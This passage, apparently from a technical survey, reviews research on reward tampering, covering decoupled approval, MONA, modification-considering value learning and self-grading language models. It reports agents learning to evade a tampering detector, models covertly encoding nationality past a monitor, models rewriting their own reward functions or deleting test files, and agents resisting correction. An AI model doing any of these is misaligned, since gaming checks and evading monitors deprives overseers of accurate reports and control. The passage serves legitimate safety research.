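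Whether θ is fixed also affects how well the players can learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives learning guarantees when preferences don't respond to what the players do, and proves that such guarantees fail if an adversary can choose the preferences in response. In its counterexample, the assistant must guess which of N preferences the person has, but she has only N − 1 signals. Every learning algorithm then falls short of the best strategies in hindsight by at least (N − 2)/(2N) per round, which is 0.4 for ten preferences. An adversary is a worst case, harsher than a person whose tastes shift under a system's influence.

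One could try to restore the assistance game by making the person's current preferences part of the state and using a fixed θ to score every way those preferences might develop. Carroll and colleagues reply that enlarging the state doesn't settle which scores are right. The difficulty lies in what "true" reward means, not in missing evidence or a bad human model, because they assume throughout that the system knows every reward function and how each action would change the person. Their formal model can't supply that meaning, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. For example, if Bob were a pupil who hated mathematics until he had learned some, the policy that changes his preferences would look like good teaching.

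## How the conditions fare in trained systems

A proof that an optimal agent has no incentive to tamper does not show that a trained agent won't tamper. Training can produce a hack that leaves the agent worse off by its own objective, and it can also fail to find a hack that the objective rewards.

### Screening experience before learning from it

Modification-Considering Value Learning, a method from Opryshko and colleagues, approximates the design in which an agent scores every future by its present reward function. It applies that standard only to what the agent learns. The agent can still press a button that gives a false reward, but it discards the experience if learning from it would lead to behaviour it currently rates as worse.

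To judge this, the agent keeps a reward model R̂, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function Q̂, which estimates the long-run reward. It tests an experience only when the observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction. It then trains two copies of its networks, one with the experience and one without, for 5,000 steps each by default, and scores each run of n steps as

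Σₜ γᵗ R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q̂(sₙ, aₙ)

where t runs from 0 to n − 1, and R̂ and Q̂ stay frozen at their present settings.

One test environment is a version of the grid with rocks and diamonds, in which a switch changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to 10. A copy of the agent that trains on this reward starts pushing rocks, but the frozen reward model still scores diamonds higher, so the agent discards the experience. The test failed when Opryshko and colleagues replaced this long forecast with a comparison of policies before and after a single training step. The policy changes only once the value function, which is part of the standard the agent uses to judge policies, has begun to assign the hack a higher value.

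Tests of the screening method covered four grids and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. One robot arm could earn a false bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. The ordinary learners hacked their rewards. The screened agents performed about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the true reward, but screening made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

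Screening explains only part of this success. In five of the seven tasks, an agent without screening matched the oracle by freezing its reward model after the initial hack-free training and learning from that model's predictions. Screening clearly helped in a grid where taking a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present. Without screening, nine of ten runs in that grid did worse than the oracle's worst run. In the one grid where Opryshko and colleagues left out the initial training, screening gave no protection.

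In another grid, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only because its designers supplied a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. Everitt and Hutter's Theorem 22 likewise requires a utility function that depends on the inner state, and the designers' model provided access to that state.

The guarantee is also loose in practice. With the default settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the score can be wrong by up to 15.7 times the reward model's largest error, plus 0.21 times the value function's largest error. A reward-model error of 0.02 could therefore make a score wrong by 0.31, and the agent could lose 0.63 in true value by accepting an experience. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real losses to be smaller, because the two scores being compared come from the same networks and their errors partly cancel.

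Like other agents that judge the future by their present values, this one can resist correction, because experience that would correct a wrong initial reward model may fail the test. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a small network instead screens updates against a fixed standard, accepting an update only if it can still recover a set of required judgements about harm. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, but they acted in a finite world whose harms the designer had listed in advance.

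### Asking about one action while taking another

An older method, from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), separates the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks a supervisor to rate how good the other is, including its long-term consequences. It then uses her rating to adjust only the probability of the action it asked about. In earlier work on decoupled feedback, the agent learned about other states, whereas here it learns about other actions in its present state.

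Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. The agent currently tampers 20% of the time.

| Action rated | Average rating if the agent takes that action | Average rating if the agent draws its action separately |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

Ordinary training reinforces tampering because only tampering receives the extra 10. With separate draws, the corruption raises the ratings for tampering and working by the same amount, so working is still rated 1 higher.

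The proof generalises this cancellation. A policy-gradient method changes the network's parameters in proportion to the rating times ∇ log π(k), where k is the action rated and π(k) is its probability. If c is the corruption, its average contribution is

E[c ∇ log π(k)] = E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)] = 0

The first step uses the independence of the two draws. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with honest ratings. This result covers the direction of training as well as the optimal policy, but it does not guarantee that a neural network will reach the optimum.

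Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The agent receives feedback through the distance between two blocks, which it can push or throw. The table gives averages over two runs for most agents.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
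| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent has nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably accidental, and decoupled approval reduces tampering to the same level. Most of the fall from 78% comes from learning from approval without looking ahead, and decoupling accounts for the rest. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

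The approval in these experiments came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the supervisor was unusually reliable. The proof also assumes that tampering changes every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues note that the proof fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise only their own rating. In the example above, if tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, the average rating for tampering would be 10p, where p is the probability that the agent tampers. Training would discourage tampering when p was below 0.1 and favour it above that.

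A Q-learning version could converge to tampering if it left out a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. The feedback was the same with and without the correction, so knowing what signal an algorithm receives is not enough to tell what it will learn to do.

### Giving up long-range plans

The agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered when their route to the apples took them past the blocks, but did not seek out chances to tamper. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) build on this short-sightedness in *MONA*. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later, so no reward from later steps flows back to earlier ones. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas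 an ordinary agent does.

Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to write tests for a programming task and then write code to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which earned a high reward even though its code did badly on separate, better tests. The myopically trained model earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code. They ran each method ten times and gave both the same feedback.

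In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summaries. The data were constructed so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. Ordinary training produced summaries whose tone secretly conveyed nationality, while the myopically trained model's decisions did not depend on it. The monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality mattered little. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still avoided them, probably because it already tended to do so before training.

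The third experiment used a grid in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera can deliver two boxes, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues mainly computed the best policy for each planning horizon rather than training an agent, so this experiment is evidence that the incentive exists, and the evidence about what training produces comes from the language-model experiments.

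The drawback is that the agent cannot learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems. It also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as hard-coding the expected answers, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action. The protection disappears if approval depends on results. When a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task and its result was used as the approval, the summaries again conveyed nationality.

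### A harmful hack that gains almost nothing

A small experiment shows training going wrong although tampering offers little. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a search algorithm to design an internal reward that helps an agent explore. The agent has four "needs", which it relieves by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door. Its internal reward at each step is the fall in

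V = Σₖ wₖ hₖ²

where hₖ is the level of a need and wₖ its weight. Over an episode these falls add up to the starting value of V minus its final value, so no behaviour can earn more than the starting value, 0.64.

Metoyer then trained agents on a task with a key and a locked door, with and without a free action that sets every need to zero. All 20 runs solved the task without the action, but only 4 did with it, and the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The action raised the internal reward only from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode. An agent that took the action once and promptly solved the task would have collected nearly all of that internal reward and the task reward too, so the lower success rate reflects a failure to learn the best policy.

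It is less clear that the agents became fixated on the button. Near the end of training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected if they chose among the seven actions at random, and their behaviour was still fairly random. One possible explanation, which Metoyer did not test, is that a press removes guidance the agent depends on. Three of the four needs never grow back, so after a press the agent earns nothing extra for picking up the key or opening the door. But agents with no internal reward had a higher success rate, 0.286, although Metoyer used different random seeds for them. The experiment covers one task and one reward, and pressing the button carried no penalty.

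### Language models that can influence their scores

A language model that grades its own work has a simpler way to tamper. If honest work earns at most r per step and the model can always award itself 1, each step of honest work earns at least 1 − r less than tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests whether models learn this strategy in training. Africa and Ting trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks. The reward was an outside score, the model's own grade, or an outside score while the model also produced a grade that didn't affect the reward.

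When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 with outside scores. On summarisation, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Because the models were already overconfident, the difference of 0.37 is a better estimate than 0.92 of what control over the reward added. The effect depended on the task. Grades exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 when the models classified film reviews, and Mistral-7B still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

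Models have also edited the reward itself, though rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but neither retraining against gaming nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. Such a series of tasks may not arise naturally, according to the review. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives coding agents chances to cheat, compared agents from three companies. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file.

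More often, models score well on a faulty measure without touching the code behind it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of several safety grids, including the one with the tomatoes and the bucket. On that grid, without training on it, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.26 but a true reward of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned 5.01 on both. The prompts did not explain the task, so GPT-5-mini's gap could reflect confusion as well as a preference for the false signal. When they trained smaller models directly on some of the other grids, optimising the observed reward widened the gap between observed and true reward. The models settled on strategies that earned high rewards early and never found the safe ones.

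Good behaviour can be just as misleading. In a grid that tests whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached a true reward of 41.27, about the maximum. Its written reasoning shows that it walked into the interruption square because it had mistaken it for an item to collect.
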